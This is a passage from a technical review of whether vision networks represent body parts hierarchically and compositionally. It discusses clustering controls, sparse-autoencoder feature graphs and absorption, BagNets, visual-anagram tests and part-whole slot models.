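One control is to crop and shift the photographs so that each part appears in many places, then compare arms, legs and torsos taken from the same grid positions. Another is to average the vectors at each grid position over thousands of unrelated photographs and subtract that average from every vector at that position. The second method is easier, but it also removes patterns common to photographs, such as sky at the top.

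Position is unlikely to explain everything. The gymnast's leg factor stayed on her legs when they moved, which a factor for one region of the frame wouldn't do. And the layer that Islam and colleagues added was trained to extract position, so it could succeed even if position contributed little to the distances between vectors.

### Comparison data built to be flat

Statistical tests for hierarchical clustering mostly address a different question from whether the data form a hierarchy. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) tests individual splits in a dendrogram. It simulates data from a single bell-shaped distribution, clusters it with the same algorithm, and checks how often the simulated split is as strong as the one in the real data. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to the merges, since real structure should survive small changes.

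Both approaches can show that a split is arbitrary when it cuts through a smooth range of vectors, such as the range between hip and fingertip. But the arms, legs and torsos in the flat data are real clusters, so the splits between them should pass the first test. The false limb cluster would also persist under small perturbations, because a merge cost of 100 is well below 160.

The right comparison is data with the same parts but no limb cluster. A researcher can make it from the real vectors:

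1. Use the outlines to collect the arm, leg, torso and background vectors.
2. Calculate the centre of each body part and each vector's deviation from its centre.
3. Move the three centres to the corners of an equilateral triangle, keeping their average position and their total squared distance from it.
4. Add the deviations back, and leave the background unchanged.
5. Run the full procedure on the result, with the same sampling, values of k and starting points.

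The new vectors may contain negative numbers. For NMF, the researcher can set these to zero, then check that the centres are still about equally far apart.

These copies keep the part sizes and scatter of the real photographs, so they also show whether the other controls have worked. If arms and legs merge first in most of the flat copies, the sampling or scaling still favours that merge.

Nineteen copies, each made from a different random resample of the photographs, are enough for a basic test. If the real data were statistically like the copies, the real gap between the arm–leg merge and the next merge would be the largest of the twenty gaps about 5% of the time. At the speed reported for DFF, the extra factorisations would take about an hour per layer.

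## Hierarchies among the features of newer vision models

Most recent work on hierarchies in vision models uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of clusters, and transformers instead of CNNs. The hierarchy consists of links between features in an SAE's dictionary, such as from "bird" to "chicken". Using SAEs instead of clusters matters for body parts because k-means with a given k puts an arm patch in a single cluster, while an SAE can describe the same patch with features for body, limb and arm, all active at once.

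### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

An SAE is a small network with two steps. The encoder turns a vector x into a longer list of numbers z, one for each feature in the dictionary, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

E and D are learned matrices, e and d are learned offsets, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of z at zero. Some designs keep them at zero by penalising the sum of the activations in z, while others keep only the largest few activations and set the rest to zero.

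Like an SAE, DFF approximates a vector by adding up non-negative amounts of several directions. But an SAE's directions can contain negative numbers, and an SAE usually has far more directions than there are channels. A typical dictionary has 6,144 features for vectors of 768 numbers, with 64 features active at a time.

This approach does not require a transformer. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the early layers of InceptionV1, a CNN also known as GoogLeNet, using vectors from 10 grid positions in each ImageNet photograph. Features learned this way have heat maps, as DFF's factors do.

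Many transformer studies instead use one vector for the whole image. Some take the class token, an extra vector that gathers information from all the patches. The closest equivalent in a CNN is the average over all grid positions. An SAE trained on such vectors can learn a feature for images that contain a gymnast, but its features have no location, so they can't show whether arm patches resemble leg patches.

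### Parents and children

To find links between features, Wittenmayer and colleagues measure how often one is active when another is. For a possible parent p and child c, the score is

C(p, c) = (total activation of c on patches where p is also active) / (total activation of c)

Suppose an arm feature is active on four patches, with strengths of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and a body feature is active on the first three. The score is 12/13, or 0.92. If the threshold is 0.9, "body" becomes a parent of "arm". The score in the other direction is low because the body feature is also active on many torso and leg patches.

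This is the inclusion score for clusters, with a weight added for each patch, and it has the same weakness. A feature that is active on 95% of all patches scores about 0.95 as the parent of almost any feature, whatever the two features mean. A feature can also have several parents, so the links form a graph instead of a tree.

Wittenmayer and colleagues compute the score on patches because whole images produce false links. Cows often stand in fields, for example, so "cow" and "field" are active on many of the same pictures. The problem is worse for body parts, because most pictures that show an arm also show a body, and vice versa. The score would be high in both directions and couldn't identify the parent.

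Their own graph, built on patches from a transformer, mixes kinds and parts, as in the earlier turtle example. In a user study of about 1,000 features, five people rated the links for each feature, mostly favourably. But they judged only how closely the concepts were related, so the ratings don't show which links are part-whole relations.

### How a child can silence its parent

Sparsity works against this kind of hierarchy. Suppose a patch of arm has the vector (1, 1), where the first number stands for "body" and the second for "arm". An SAE with the body direction (1, 0) can reproduce the patch exactly in several ways, depending on the direction it learns for arms:

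| Direction of the arm feature | Activation of body | Activation of arm | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| (1, 1) | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The activations are for directions scaled to length 1. A penalty on their sum favours the last row, where the arm feature has taken over the body's contribution, which researchers call absorption. The body feature is then active on torsos and legs but not on arms, so C(body, arm) is zero and the link disappears. Keeping a fixed number of activations in an SAE similarly encourages absorption, because turning off the parent frees a place for another feature.

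The middle row shows a milder form, in which both features stay active but compete. If the second number in the patch's vector rises from 1 to 1.5 while the first stays at 1, the body's activation falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so stronger evidence for an arm looks like weaker evidence for a body. The link remains in the graph.

The patch's vector is the same in all three rows. A missing link may therefore come from how the SAE was trained, so it is weak evidence against a hierarchy in the network. Distances between the original vectors don't depend on the SAE, which is one reason to keep measuring them.

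### Six designs tested on three models

Grandien and colleagues tested six SAE designs against one set of requirements for a hierarchy:

| Requirement | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| A feature has a coherent meaning | Similarity of the images that activate it |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings are related | Similarity of their strongest images |
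| An active child implies an active parent | Share of the child's images on which the parent is active |
| The parent is at least as active as the child | Share of their joint images where this holds |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's images with at least one active child |
| Parent and child strengthen together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

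The first design, TopK, keeps the 64 largest activations and has no built-in hierarchy. Two "Matryoshka" designs, named after nested Russian dolls, reconstruct each vector several times. One uses the first 96 features of the dictionary, then the first 288, and so on up to all 6,144. The other can use the whole dictionary each time but varies how many features may be active, starting at 64. A fourth design, EWG-SAE, divides the dictionary into separate groups with different sparsity penalties.

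The fifth, matching pursuit, comes from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). It selects one feature at a time, subtracts that feature's contribution and looks for the next one in what remains.

Only the sixth, H-SAE, has explicit parent features. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed it for language models in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. It represents "corgi" as the sum of "dog" and whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Each parent has a small SAE, which runs only when the parent is active and lets only one child feature be active at a time. This limit suits breeds and could suit single patches, since most show one body part, but it doesn't suit a vector for a whole gymnast, who has arms, legs and a torso at once.

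Grandien and colleagues trained all six on vectors from three models. For CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, and for DINOv2, they used one vector per image. For Gemma-4, a multimodal language model, they used a vector at each of 280 image positions. They built the graphs with the score described above and a threshold of 0.9, except for H-SAE, whose links are fixed. They also removed features with extremely many children, which excluded many of the features that are active almost everywhere.

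A chain from body to limbs to arms needs three levels, but few features reached the third:

| Design | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 80 of 2,120 | 102 of 833 | 28 of 854 |
| EWG-SAE | 3 of 974 | 1 of 465 | 6 of 1,096 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 2 of 1,012 | 0 of 428 | 14 of 639 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 1,147 of 3,341 | 315 of 1,976 | 588 of 2,905 |
| H-SAE | 0 of 6,137 | 0 of 6,137 | 0 of 6,137 |
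| Matching pursuit | no graph | no graph | 0 of 245 |

The figures are three-run averages of the number of features at the third level or deeper, out of all features in the graph. H-SAE can't go deeper than two levels by design. Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity regularly went deeper, but its lower levels are weaker than the count suggests. On CLIP, about 1,700 of its features were active on mostly the same images as their closest sibling, so many may be near-duplicates. Children were clearly more specific than their parents at the top of the graph, but much less so further down.

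Matching pursuit reconstructed CLIP's vectors best, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% to 14% for the others. But it produced no graph, probably because subtracting one feature leaves little for similar features to explain. So good reconstruction does not indicate whether an SAE will reveal a hierarchy.

H-SAE failed in the opposite way. Its parent and child features were active together, as the design requires, but the children often had no recognisable meaning. For example, one parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

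Soft absorption affected every design that produced a graph. On average, parents and children strengthened together, but in many groups the parent weakened as its children strengthened. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent links could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

The examples shown are mainly kind-of relations, with some looser associations. "Birds" includes chickens, which divide into roosters, hens and eggs, but also angels, presumably because of their wings. "Pool" covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, a grouping that makes sense only in English and probably comes from CLIP's captions.

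The researchers also validated the specificity measure on kinds, using ImageNet's official category tree. In 94% of parent-child pairs, the child's images were more alike than the parent's. There is no reason to expect the same of parts, because pictures of arms can vary as much as pictures of bodies.

The CLIP and DINOv2 results are only indirect evidence about part hierarchies such as arms and bodies. They show that SAEs do not readily produce three-level hierarchies even for kinds, which have plenty of examples in image labels and captions. The Gemma-4 results are closer to the 2018 setting because they come from separate positions, and their shallow graphs are weak evidence against part hierarchies. But no one compared those features with part outlines, and absorption could have removed a limb level from the SAE features even if the model's vectors contain one.

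### ImageNet's categories in DINOv2

In a smaller study, *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for a known hierarchy, the ImageNet category tree, instead of building a new one. They trained 40 SAEs on DINOv2's class token, one for each layer, and checked whether the ImageNet classes that activated a feature formed a complete branch of the tree.

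A feature's coverage is the share of classes that activate it within the smallest category containing all of those classes. A feature active on grey whales and killer whales, the only two whales in ImageNet, has a coverage of 1. If it were also active on submarines, the smallest shared category would include nearly everything, and its coverage would drop to about 0.003.

In the early layers, the class token contained almost no usable information about the image. A linear classifier performed poorly on it, and the SAEs could reconstruct it with very few active features. By layer 24, most active features responded to either a single class or many unrelated ones. One exception responded to seven kinds of bird, a coverage of 0.119. High coverage became more common in later layers, and layer 36 had 90 features that covered a category of two or more classes completely, including whales, warships,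 woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. (The paper's discussion states that early layers align better with the hierarchy, but its results show the opposite.)

DINOv2 learned without labels, so these categories are more surprising than the blocks of mistakes that Alsallakh and colleagues found in classifiers. But 90 features are less than 1% of the dictionary. Olson and colleagues also assessed each feature on its own and didn't test whether the whale feature has separate child features for grey and killer whales, or whether it stays active when those features are active. And the class token can't show how a whale's tail relates to its body.

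### Corners of a region instead of branches

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) question in *Into the Rabbit Hull* whether separate directions describe DINOv2's vectors well. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the model's vectors at individual positions and found several patterns that complicate the search for parts.

The 50 features that contributed most to segmentation all followed boundaries such as the edges of limbs. This makes it more plausible that the gymnast's two factors at k = 2 separated the edge of her body from its interior, although DINOv2 is a very different network from VGG-19. Other features were active everywhere except on the object, and this activation disappeared when the researchers covered the object. A "rabbit" feature of this sort is active on the grass, so its heat map is a poor guide to its meaning.

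They also compared how often two features were active together with how similar their directions were. The correlation was only 0.28, and they note that the method itself may produce some of that correlation. A graph built from joint activation can therefore look very different from a tree built from distances, even for the same layer.

Their alternative, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, describes each vector as a sum of weighted averages. Each average mixes a set of prototypes, using weights that are never negative and add up to 1. All possible mixtures of one set fill a region whose corners are prototypes. A patch of rabbit might combine a point from a region of animals, a point from a region of positions in the image and a point from a region of depths:

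x = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼaᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1 for each active region i

Here aᵢⱼ is prototype j of region i, and only a few regions are active for any patch. The paper suggests that one region could represent the category of an object or part. Arm, leg and torso would then be corners of the same region, with no limb category above arm and leg.

The architecture of transformers gives a reason to expect vectors of this shape. Each attention head, the component that passes information between positions, outputs a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, and the layer then sums the outputs of its heads. A convolution also computes weighted sums, but its weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1. The argument therefore doesn't apply to CNNs, though their vectors could still have this shape.

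The evidence for DINOv2 is suggestive. A straight line between two vectors quickly leads away from real vectors, while a path through near neighbours stays close to them. Mixtures of just 10 prototypes per image reconstruct the vectors about as well as the SAE, but the comparison favours the prototypes because the researchers chose a new set for each image and used one SAE dictionary for all images. Fel and colleagues call the results preliminary and acknowledge that other geometries could produce them.

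They also prove that one layer's vectors alone generally don't determine the regions. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two opposite triangles and also of three line segments, so someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell whether it came from two regions with three corners each or three regions with two corners each.

For body parts, the two pictures can be written out as small sums. In a tree of features, an arm patch is twice "body" plus "limb" plus "arm", while a torso patch is twice "body" plus "torso". In the second picture, a patch is twice "body" plus one corner of a region for parts. A third version adds a region for shape, with arms and legs at its "thin" corner and torsos at its "broad" corner. If all the components have length 1 and are at right angles, the distances are:

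| | Tree | Region for parts | Regions for parts and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm to leg | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Arm to torso | 1.73 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Does a balance beam share what arms and legs share? | No | No | Yes, if it is thin |

The middle column is the flat comparison data from the previous section in another form, with no limb cluster. "Limb" is just the edge between the arm and leg corners, and few real patches would lie along it because arms and legs seldom touch. Patches of shoulder and hip would lie between the torso and a limb. (They might do so in a CNN under either picture, since their receptive fields cover both parts.)

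Both outer columns produce a limb cluster, so finding one wouldn't show which picture is right. Thin objects such as the balance beam are more informative. A researcher could subtract the average torso vector from the average of the arm and leg vectors, then measure how strongly the resulting direction is present in thin objects with no body in view. If it is as strong there as in arms, the "limb" cluster represents a shape that arms happen to have. If it appears only on bodies, the tree is the better description.

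### Features in CNNs

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used SAEs to test for a hierarchy of parts in a CNN. But a few have trained SAEs on CNNs, and the features those SAEs learned show what such a test would have to handle.

In InceptionV1, SAE features for curves each respond to a narrow range of orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaced single directions with blocks of several directions and found that one block covers every orientation. Three regular patterns account for 89% of the block's variation. A graph of SAE features might show a "curve" parent with many children, but those children would be parts of a continuous range. In DINOv3, eyes and noses likewise occupy different places inside a block for rabbit faces, so the nose is a location within the face concept instead of a child feature with its own direction.

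Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found features for animal parts in InceptionV1's middle layers. In one example, features for animals facing left or right connect to features for animal faces in the next layer, and then to features for dog legs and fluffy white fur in the layer after that. These links run between layers, so they don't show nesting within a feature space. The evidence is also limited to selected examples. Bozoukov trained the autoencoders on the ten strongest vectors from each image to avoid backgrounds, so a test for a body cluster would need to include them.

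Other CNN features are too broad to represent parts. *SALVE* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in ResNet-18 were mostly specific to one class. It reports the same for a transformer, where the examples cover a whole church and a whole spaniel.

The closest look at parts is by Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. The network was ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern CNN that Sharma trained further to recognise 70 families of aircraft. Its last layer has a grid of 7 by 7 positions, and the SAE had 8,192 features. Several of them mostly matched a part:

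| Main pattern | Most common aircraft in the 50 strongest patches |
|---|---|
| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737, 100% |
| Struts between a biplane's wings | DH-82, 98% |
| Windows on business jets | Gulfstream, 90% |
| Windows on airliners | Boeing 737, 78% |
| Fairings under the wing flaps | A330, 36% |

None of the features responded only to its part. The landing-gear feature also responded to engines, and the fairing feature to other areas of the fuselage. Some features also combine a part with a kind of aircraft, since there are separate ones for windows on business jets and on airliners. If these two had a common parent, it would be "window", and each would represent a kind of window. A part hierarchy would also need a link from "window" to a larger part such as "fuselage", and Sharma didn't look for one.

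Sharma tested whether the features matter to the classifier. Blurring the strongest patch and its neighbours changed the prediction in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area of the same size. But switching off a single feature across the whole image never changed the prediction. The features point to areas the classifier relies on, while the evidence is spread over many features. A test for a limb level should therefore cover groups of related features as well as single ones, because a network could represent limbs without one feature dedicated to them.

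## Whether nested clusters show compositional representation

Nested clusters show which patches a layer represents as alike, but not whether the network represents how the parts fit together. Suppose the tests described so far found a limb cluster inside a body cluster in an ordinary CNN, and the controls ruled out size, overlap and position as explanations. The same nested clusters might still appear if someone edited the photographs so that the gymnast's arms grew from her hips and her legs from her shoulders.

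### What composition requires

The words "stop" and "pots" contain the same letters, so anyone who tells them apart must use the order of the letters as well. Similarly, a compositional representation of an object combines reusable representations of its parts with their relations. A researcher can test each ingredient:

| Requirement | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| One representation of a part serves for different wholes | Find an arm direction using gymnasts, then use it to detect arms on swimmers, babies and statues | It detects only gymnasts' arms |
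| The network represents relations between parts | Train a linear classifier on the vector at the hand to tell "hand above head" from "hand below head", then test it on new people | Accuracy is close to 50% |
| The whole depends on both parts and relations | Replace one part, or rearrange the parts without replacing any, and measure the change in the representation of the whole | Either change makes no difference |

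The classifier in the second test gets only the vector at the hand because it could compute the relation from the whole grid. The photographs should also show hands at the same heights in the frame whether they are above or below the head, since the vector may encode its own position.

Compositional representation does not require nested clusters. Letters don't have to resemble one another to spell "stop", and a network could combine arms, legs and torsos correctly even if their vectors were all equally far apart. Nested clusters also don't establish composition, since arms and legs could form a perfect limb cluster in a network that does not represent bodies compositionally.

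A compositional layer could use one direction for a part and another for its relation to other parts. For example, a raised arm might have the vector (5, 4) and a lowered arm (5, 1), where the first number stands for "arm" and the second for height relative to the head. If an arm had the same vector in every pose, the vector would contain no information about where the head is, and if the vector changed completely with the pose, no single direction would detect arms.

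### The case for composition

The evidence for reuse is fairly good. Part clusters appear in networks trained without part labels, and the gymnast's leg factor stays on her legs as they move. Collins and colleagues also found meaningful factors for the pyramids and the Taj Mahal, although neither is an ImageNet label. However, they fitted each set of photographs separately, so the gymnast's legs and the elephants' legs have different factors. Vielhaben and colleagues found wheel concepts close together across four kinds of vehicle, which is better evidence that one region of feature space represents the same part in several wholes.

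There is also a theoretical reason to expect networks to learn parts. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) trained networks on artificial data from the random hierarchy model. Each class label generates a short sequence of high-level features, each of those generates a sequence of lower-level features, and so on. If every sequence has s features and there are L levels, the final input has d = sᴸ features. Each label or feature can generate any of m sequences, called synonyms. The researchers choose the rules at random, and no sequence can come from two different features.

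With n classes, a deep CNN needed about n × mᴸ training examples to learn the task. A network with only two layers needed a number proportional to all the possible inputs, n × m^((d − 1)/(s − 1)). For s = 2 and n = m = 8, the formulas give:

| Levels | Input size | Examples a deep CNN needs | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 281 trillion |

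The deep networks needed so few examples because they learned the hierarchy. Cagnetta and colleagues replaced low-level sequences with synonyms and measured how much the activations changed, relative to how much they differed between two unrelated inputs. From the second layer on, the activations became insensitive to the replacements with the same amount of training data that the networks needed to learn the task. Correlations between low-level features and class labels also became detectable at about that amount. This suggests how a classifier could learn about arms without labels for them, since the patterns that make up an arm only need to help predict some label.

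But the theory doesn't predict a limb cluster. Synonyms are different versions of the same feature, such as a bare arm and a clothed arm, so insensitivity to synonyms would group arms with other arms, but it gives no reason for arms to be closer to legs than to torsos. The random rules also make the order of the features matter, so a network can't solve the task just by detecting which features are present. Classifying photographs might not require using the order.

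The most direct evidence of composition in a CNN comes from connections between layers. *Zoom In* (2020) traced the weights of InceptionV1 and found a dog-head detector that combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector that combines wheels and windows. The weights into the car detector favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so it responds to how the parts are arranged as well as which parts are present. These examples are hand-picked, and they involve several feature spaces instead of nested clusters in one. If CNNs do represent objects as compositions, connections between layers may show this better than a tree of clusters.

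### What shuffling leaves unchanged

DFF can't provide evidence about relations between parts, because its factors don't depend on the order of the rows in its activation matrix. They would be the same if the vectors for the gymnast's hands, knees and waist were scattered at random over the grid. K-means, dendrograms built from distances, and the inclusion score are also unaffected by such shuffling. UnSAM's rule of merging only neighbouring patches does use position, but the researchers supply that arrangement.

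One reply is that each vector already contains context, because a deep layer's receptive fields are wide. The vector at a hand could encode that the hand is at the end of an arm and above a head. Shuffling the vectors afterwards moves this information without destroying it. The shuffling argument therefore shows a limit of the clustering methods, but the network may still represent relations.

In some networks, any relations between parts that affect the prediction must be encoded within individual final vectors. ResNet-50, for example, averages these vectors over all positions and passes the result to a linear classifier, so shuffling them never changes its prediction. Shuffling can change VGG-19's prediction, because the layers after its last convolution have a separate weight for every position.

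To find out whether the vectors encode relations between parts, a researcher has to rearrange the parts in the image and run the network again.

### Classifiers that hardly need arrangement

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built classifiers that can't use the large-scale arrangement of a picture. These classifiers, called BagNets, are versions of ResNet-50 with most of the three-by-three filters replaced by one-by-one filters, which keeps the receptive fields small. A BagNet calculates the evidence for each class in each small patch, then averages it over the picture. A picture of five loose wheels would give a BagNet stronger evidence of a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

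A BagNet using patches 33 pixels wide ranked the correct label among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. VGG-16 scored 90.1%, so a network can achieve most of VGG-16's accuracy on ImageNet without information about how distant parts fit together.

BagNets also show how a classifier can learn about body parts without learning about whole bodies. Their evidence for "tench", a large fish, often came from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. A standard network could likewise learn a good finger cluster because fingers help identify a fish.

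A standard CNN might still use arrangement when it's available, so Brendel and Bethge tested several. They scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm that roughly preserves the statistics of a network's local features. VGG-16's top-five accuracy dropped only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder. The algorithm matches statistics of the network's own activations, which makes the pictures unusually easy for VGG. (It doesn't work well for ResNets.)

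They also measured whether distant parts interact. Suppose hiding a bicycle's wheel lowers the score for "bicycle" by 2 and hiding its saddle lowers it by 1. In a BagNet, hiding both should lower the score by 3 if the two parts are far enough apart. In a network that uses their arrangement, the combined effect could differ from the sum. VGG-16 showed few interactions between regions more than 30 pixels apart, a much shorter distance than that between a gymnast's hands and feet in a typical photograph. Deeper networks showed more of these interactions.

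Studies of object outlines reached similar conclusions. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) took silhouettes that networks had classified correctly and scrambled the relations between their parts. Human accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks still gave the same labels. The paper concluded that CNNs encode local edges and the relations between them, but not how these edges form a whole shape. This conclusion helps reconcile the scrambling results with the car detector in InceptionV1, since a network can be sensitive to arrangement within a small area but not across a whole object.

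In 2022 Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested networks on "Frankensteins", which York University describes as objects taken apart and put back together the wrong way. They cut silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the lower half and rejoined the pieces. The altered shapes confused people but not the networks. The method is limited because flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and a black silhouette can hide small differences in arrangement.

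All these experiments measure the network's predictions, but a CNN can encode something it doesn't use, as Islam and colleagues showed for position. The hand vector might therefore still contain the location of the head. Even so, classification accuracy doesn't support the 2018 claim, because a network can score well on ImageNet by using parts and very little information about how they are arranged.

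### Visual anagrams and newer models

Newer models do much better. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures, each pair built from a single set of 16 square pieces. For example, one set forms a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it classifies both pictures correctly, so it can't succeed by recognising the pieces alone. With nine categories, random guessing would get 1 pair in 81 right.

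They tested 86 trained models, with results including:

| Model | Trained on | Pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BagNets with patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels | Image labels | 2.8%, 1.4% and 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Image labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Image labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.8% |

The last four rows include one CNN and three transformers. The two ViT-B/16 models have the same basic design and similar ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%), so how a model is trained seems to matter a great deal. The published scores are all close to multiples of 1/72, which suggests they come from 72 pairs. If so, ResNet-50 got 12 right, where guessing would give about one, so it has some sensitivity to arrangement even though it fails on most pairs.

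The low BagNet scores rule out a simple shortcut, in which a model recognises the objects from the new patterns that form along the seams when the pieces are rearranged. BagNets can detect patterns of that size, but they scored close to chance.

Doshi and colleagues also compared the models' vectors for pairs of whole pictures, using 60 pairs of each type. In ResNet-50, two pictures made from the same pieces were more similar than two pictures of the same kind of object, at every layer. In EVA-CLIP, a transformer trained with captions, pictures of the same kind of object were more similar in the later layers, and by the final layer sharing the same pieces made no difference to similarity.

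Other kinds of shape test support the same conclusion. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested people and models on objects broken into fragments. With only 35% of the fragments left, people still recognised half of the objects, while most models were barely above chance. Larger models trained on more data did better, and GPT-4o was almost indistinguishable from people.

The anagram study gives the context reply its strongest support, though only for transformers, whose attention researchers can restrict. The anagram score dropped sharply when Doshi and colleagues let each patch in DINOv2's middle layers attend only to patches within one or two steps, but changed little when they blocked those nearby patches instead. The patches are 14 pixels wide, so the model depends on context from more than about 28 pixels away. VGG-16 showed few interactions beyond roughly that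 distance.

In a 2026 conference abstract, *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues separated position information in the vectors from content information. They report that in the high-scoring models, the position information stays intact into the deeper layers, while the vectors for local content take in context from further away. This resembles the toy example of an arm with separate numbers for "arm" and "height relative to the head", but they studied position in general, not relations between named parts.

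High anagram scores don't show that a model represents parts. The pieces are squares of a picture rather than body parts, and a model could learn the overall shape of a wolf without dividing it into head, body and tail. Doshi and colleagues say that their test doesn't directly measure composition from parts. CNN classifiers have part clusters but little sensitivity to overall arrangement. Some transformers are sensitive to arrangement, though nobody has shown that they represent it by combining parts.

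### Finding parts and inferring wholes

A model can fail to represent an object as a composition because it doesn't find the parts, or because it finds them but doesn't combine them. In *SynDaCaTE*, Levi and van der Wilk (2025) separated the two tasks using artificial pictures of lines, characters made from lines, and words made from characters. They generated the pictures, so they knew the exact type and position of every part.

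The researchers first compared a small CNN with CapsNet, a network designed to assign parts to wholes. When given pictures, CapsNet needed more training examples than the CNN to classify objects well. The researchers then trained another CNN to predict the parts in a picture and used its last hidden activations as input to new copies of both networks. Both copies learned from far fewer examples and performed about equally well. CapsNet's main weakness was therefore in finding parts, and its design gave it no clear advantage in combining them.

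A third kind of network, a set transformer, compares every part with every other. Given the true parts in random order, it predicted the characters with less than a tenth of the other networks' error. It needed at least two attention layers, and doubling the width of a single layer didn't help. DFF addresses only finding parts, so even a perfect result wouldn't show whether the network can infer a body from them.

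The same separation helps with the two slot models that Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested on PACO's annotated parts. The top-down model finds seven objects and divides each into four parts. The bottom-up model finds 32 parts and groups them into seven objects. These are the results at two IoU thresholds:

| Model and IoU threshold | Parts found | Parts found along with their predicted parent | Correct parent, among those | Found and correctly assigned, out of all parts |
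|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down, 0.5 | 2.21% | 0.73% | 96.2% | 0.70% |
| Bottom-up, 0.5 | 1.74% | 0.60% | 97.7% | 0.59% |
| Top-down, 0.25 | 10.4% | 5.6% | 91.6% | 5.1% |
| Bottom-up, 0.25 | 10.3% | 5.7% | 91.9% | 5.2% |

The top-down model finds 22 of 1,000 annotated parts at the stricter threshold. Its predicted parent also matches an annotated object for only seven of those 22, and that parent is correct for nearly all seven. These seven are probably the easiest cases, in pictures where the model outlined both the part and the object well. Accuracy falls at the looser threshold, which includes more cases.

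Much of the top-down model's accuracy also comes from its architecture. The model detects parts inside each object's mask and automatically assigns them to that object. A wheel detected inside a bicycle's mask, for example, almost certainly belongs to the bicycle. The bottom-up model has to predict which object each part belongs to, so its accuracy is somewhat more informative.

The low share of parts found doesn't show that the underlying DINOv2 features lack parts. The models use a grid of 16 by 16 positions, which is too coarse for many small parts, and the top-down model allows only four parts per object. Training also doesn't favor the divisions that PACO's annotators chose. As Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues point out, a chair can be represented as one object, as a back, seat and legs, or as many small surfaces, and any of these can reconstruct the features.

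The levels helped with some tasks even though they did not match the annotations. The top-down model's part slots gave 48.6% accuracy on questions about pictures, compared with 47.5% for seven ordinary slots. But 35 ordinary slots with no hierarchy gave 48.1%, and the original ungrouped features gave 49.3%. Higher accuracy on these questions is therefore not good evidence that a model represents parts and wholes.

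Madan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) go further in *HSA*, arguing that a hierarchy of meaningful categories can't emerge without labels because category names are human constructs. With labels for 10% of its training images, their slot model separated foreground from background much better than models trained without labels. The argument is convincing for category names, but it is too strong for the groupings themselves, since Olson and colleagues found features matching whole ImageNet categories in DINOv2, which was trained without labels. The *HSA* argument also concerns categories and individual objects, not parts, which at least have visible boundaries in many pictures.

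### Changing the arm and measuring the body

If the network builds its representation of a body from its representation of arms, changing the arm representation should change the body representation in predictable ways. Researchers can test this by intervening on the network, but not by comparing clusters. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes one such intervention, activation patching, in which a researcher alters part of a network's activations and checks whether the output changes.

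*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) provides a good standard for such tests. It gave made-up names to figures that differed in shape, layout and stroke. A "blick" differed from a "dax" in shape and from a "slup" in layout, so removing the network's representation of layout should make it confuse blicks with slups but not with daxes. To pass, a network had to score at chance on the removed property and above 75% on the others. The networks failed, even though the same properties could be labelled and manipulated in their representations.

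To test whether a network builds bodies from arms, the arm factor has to be removed in one layer and the body factor measured in a later layer. The body, limb and arm factors of a single layer all describe the same vectors, so removing one can change the others just because their directions overlap. Suppose an arm patch has the vector (2, 1, 1), where the numbers are its "body", "limb" and "arm" components. DFF's arm factor would point in roughly that direction, so subtracting it would also erase the body and limb components. The body coefficient would fall to zero even if later layers never combined arms into bodies.

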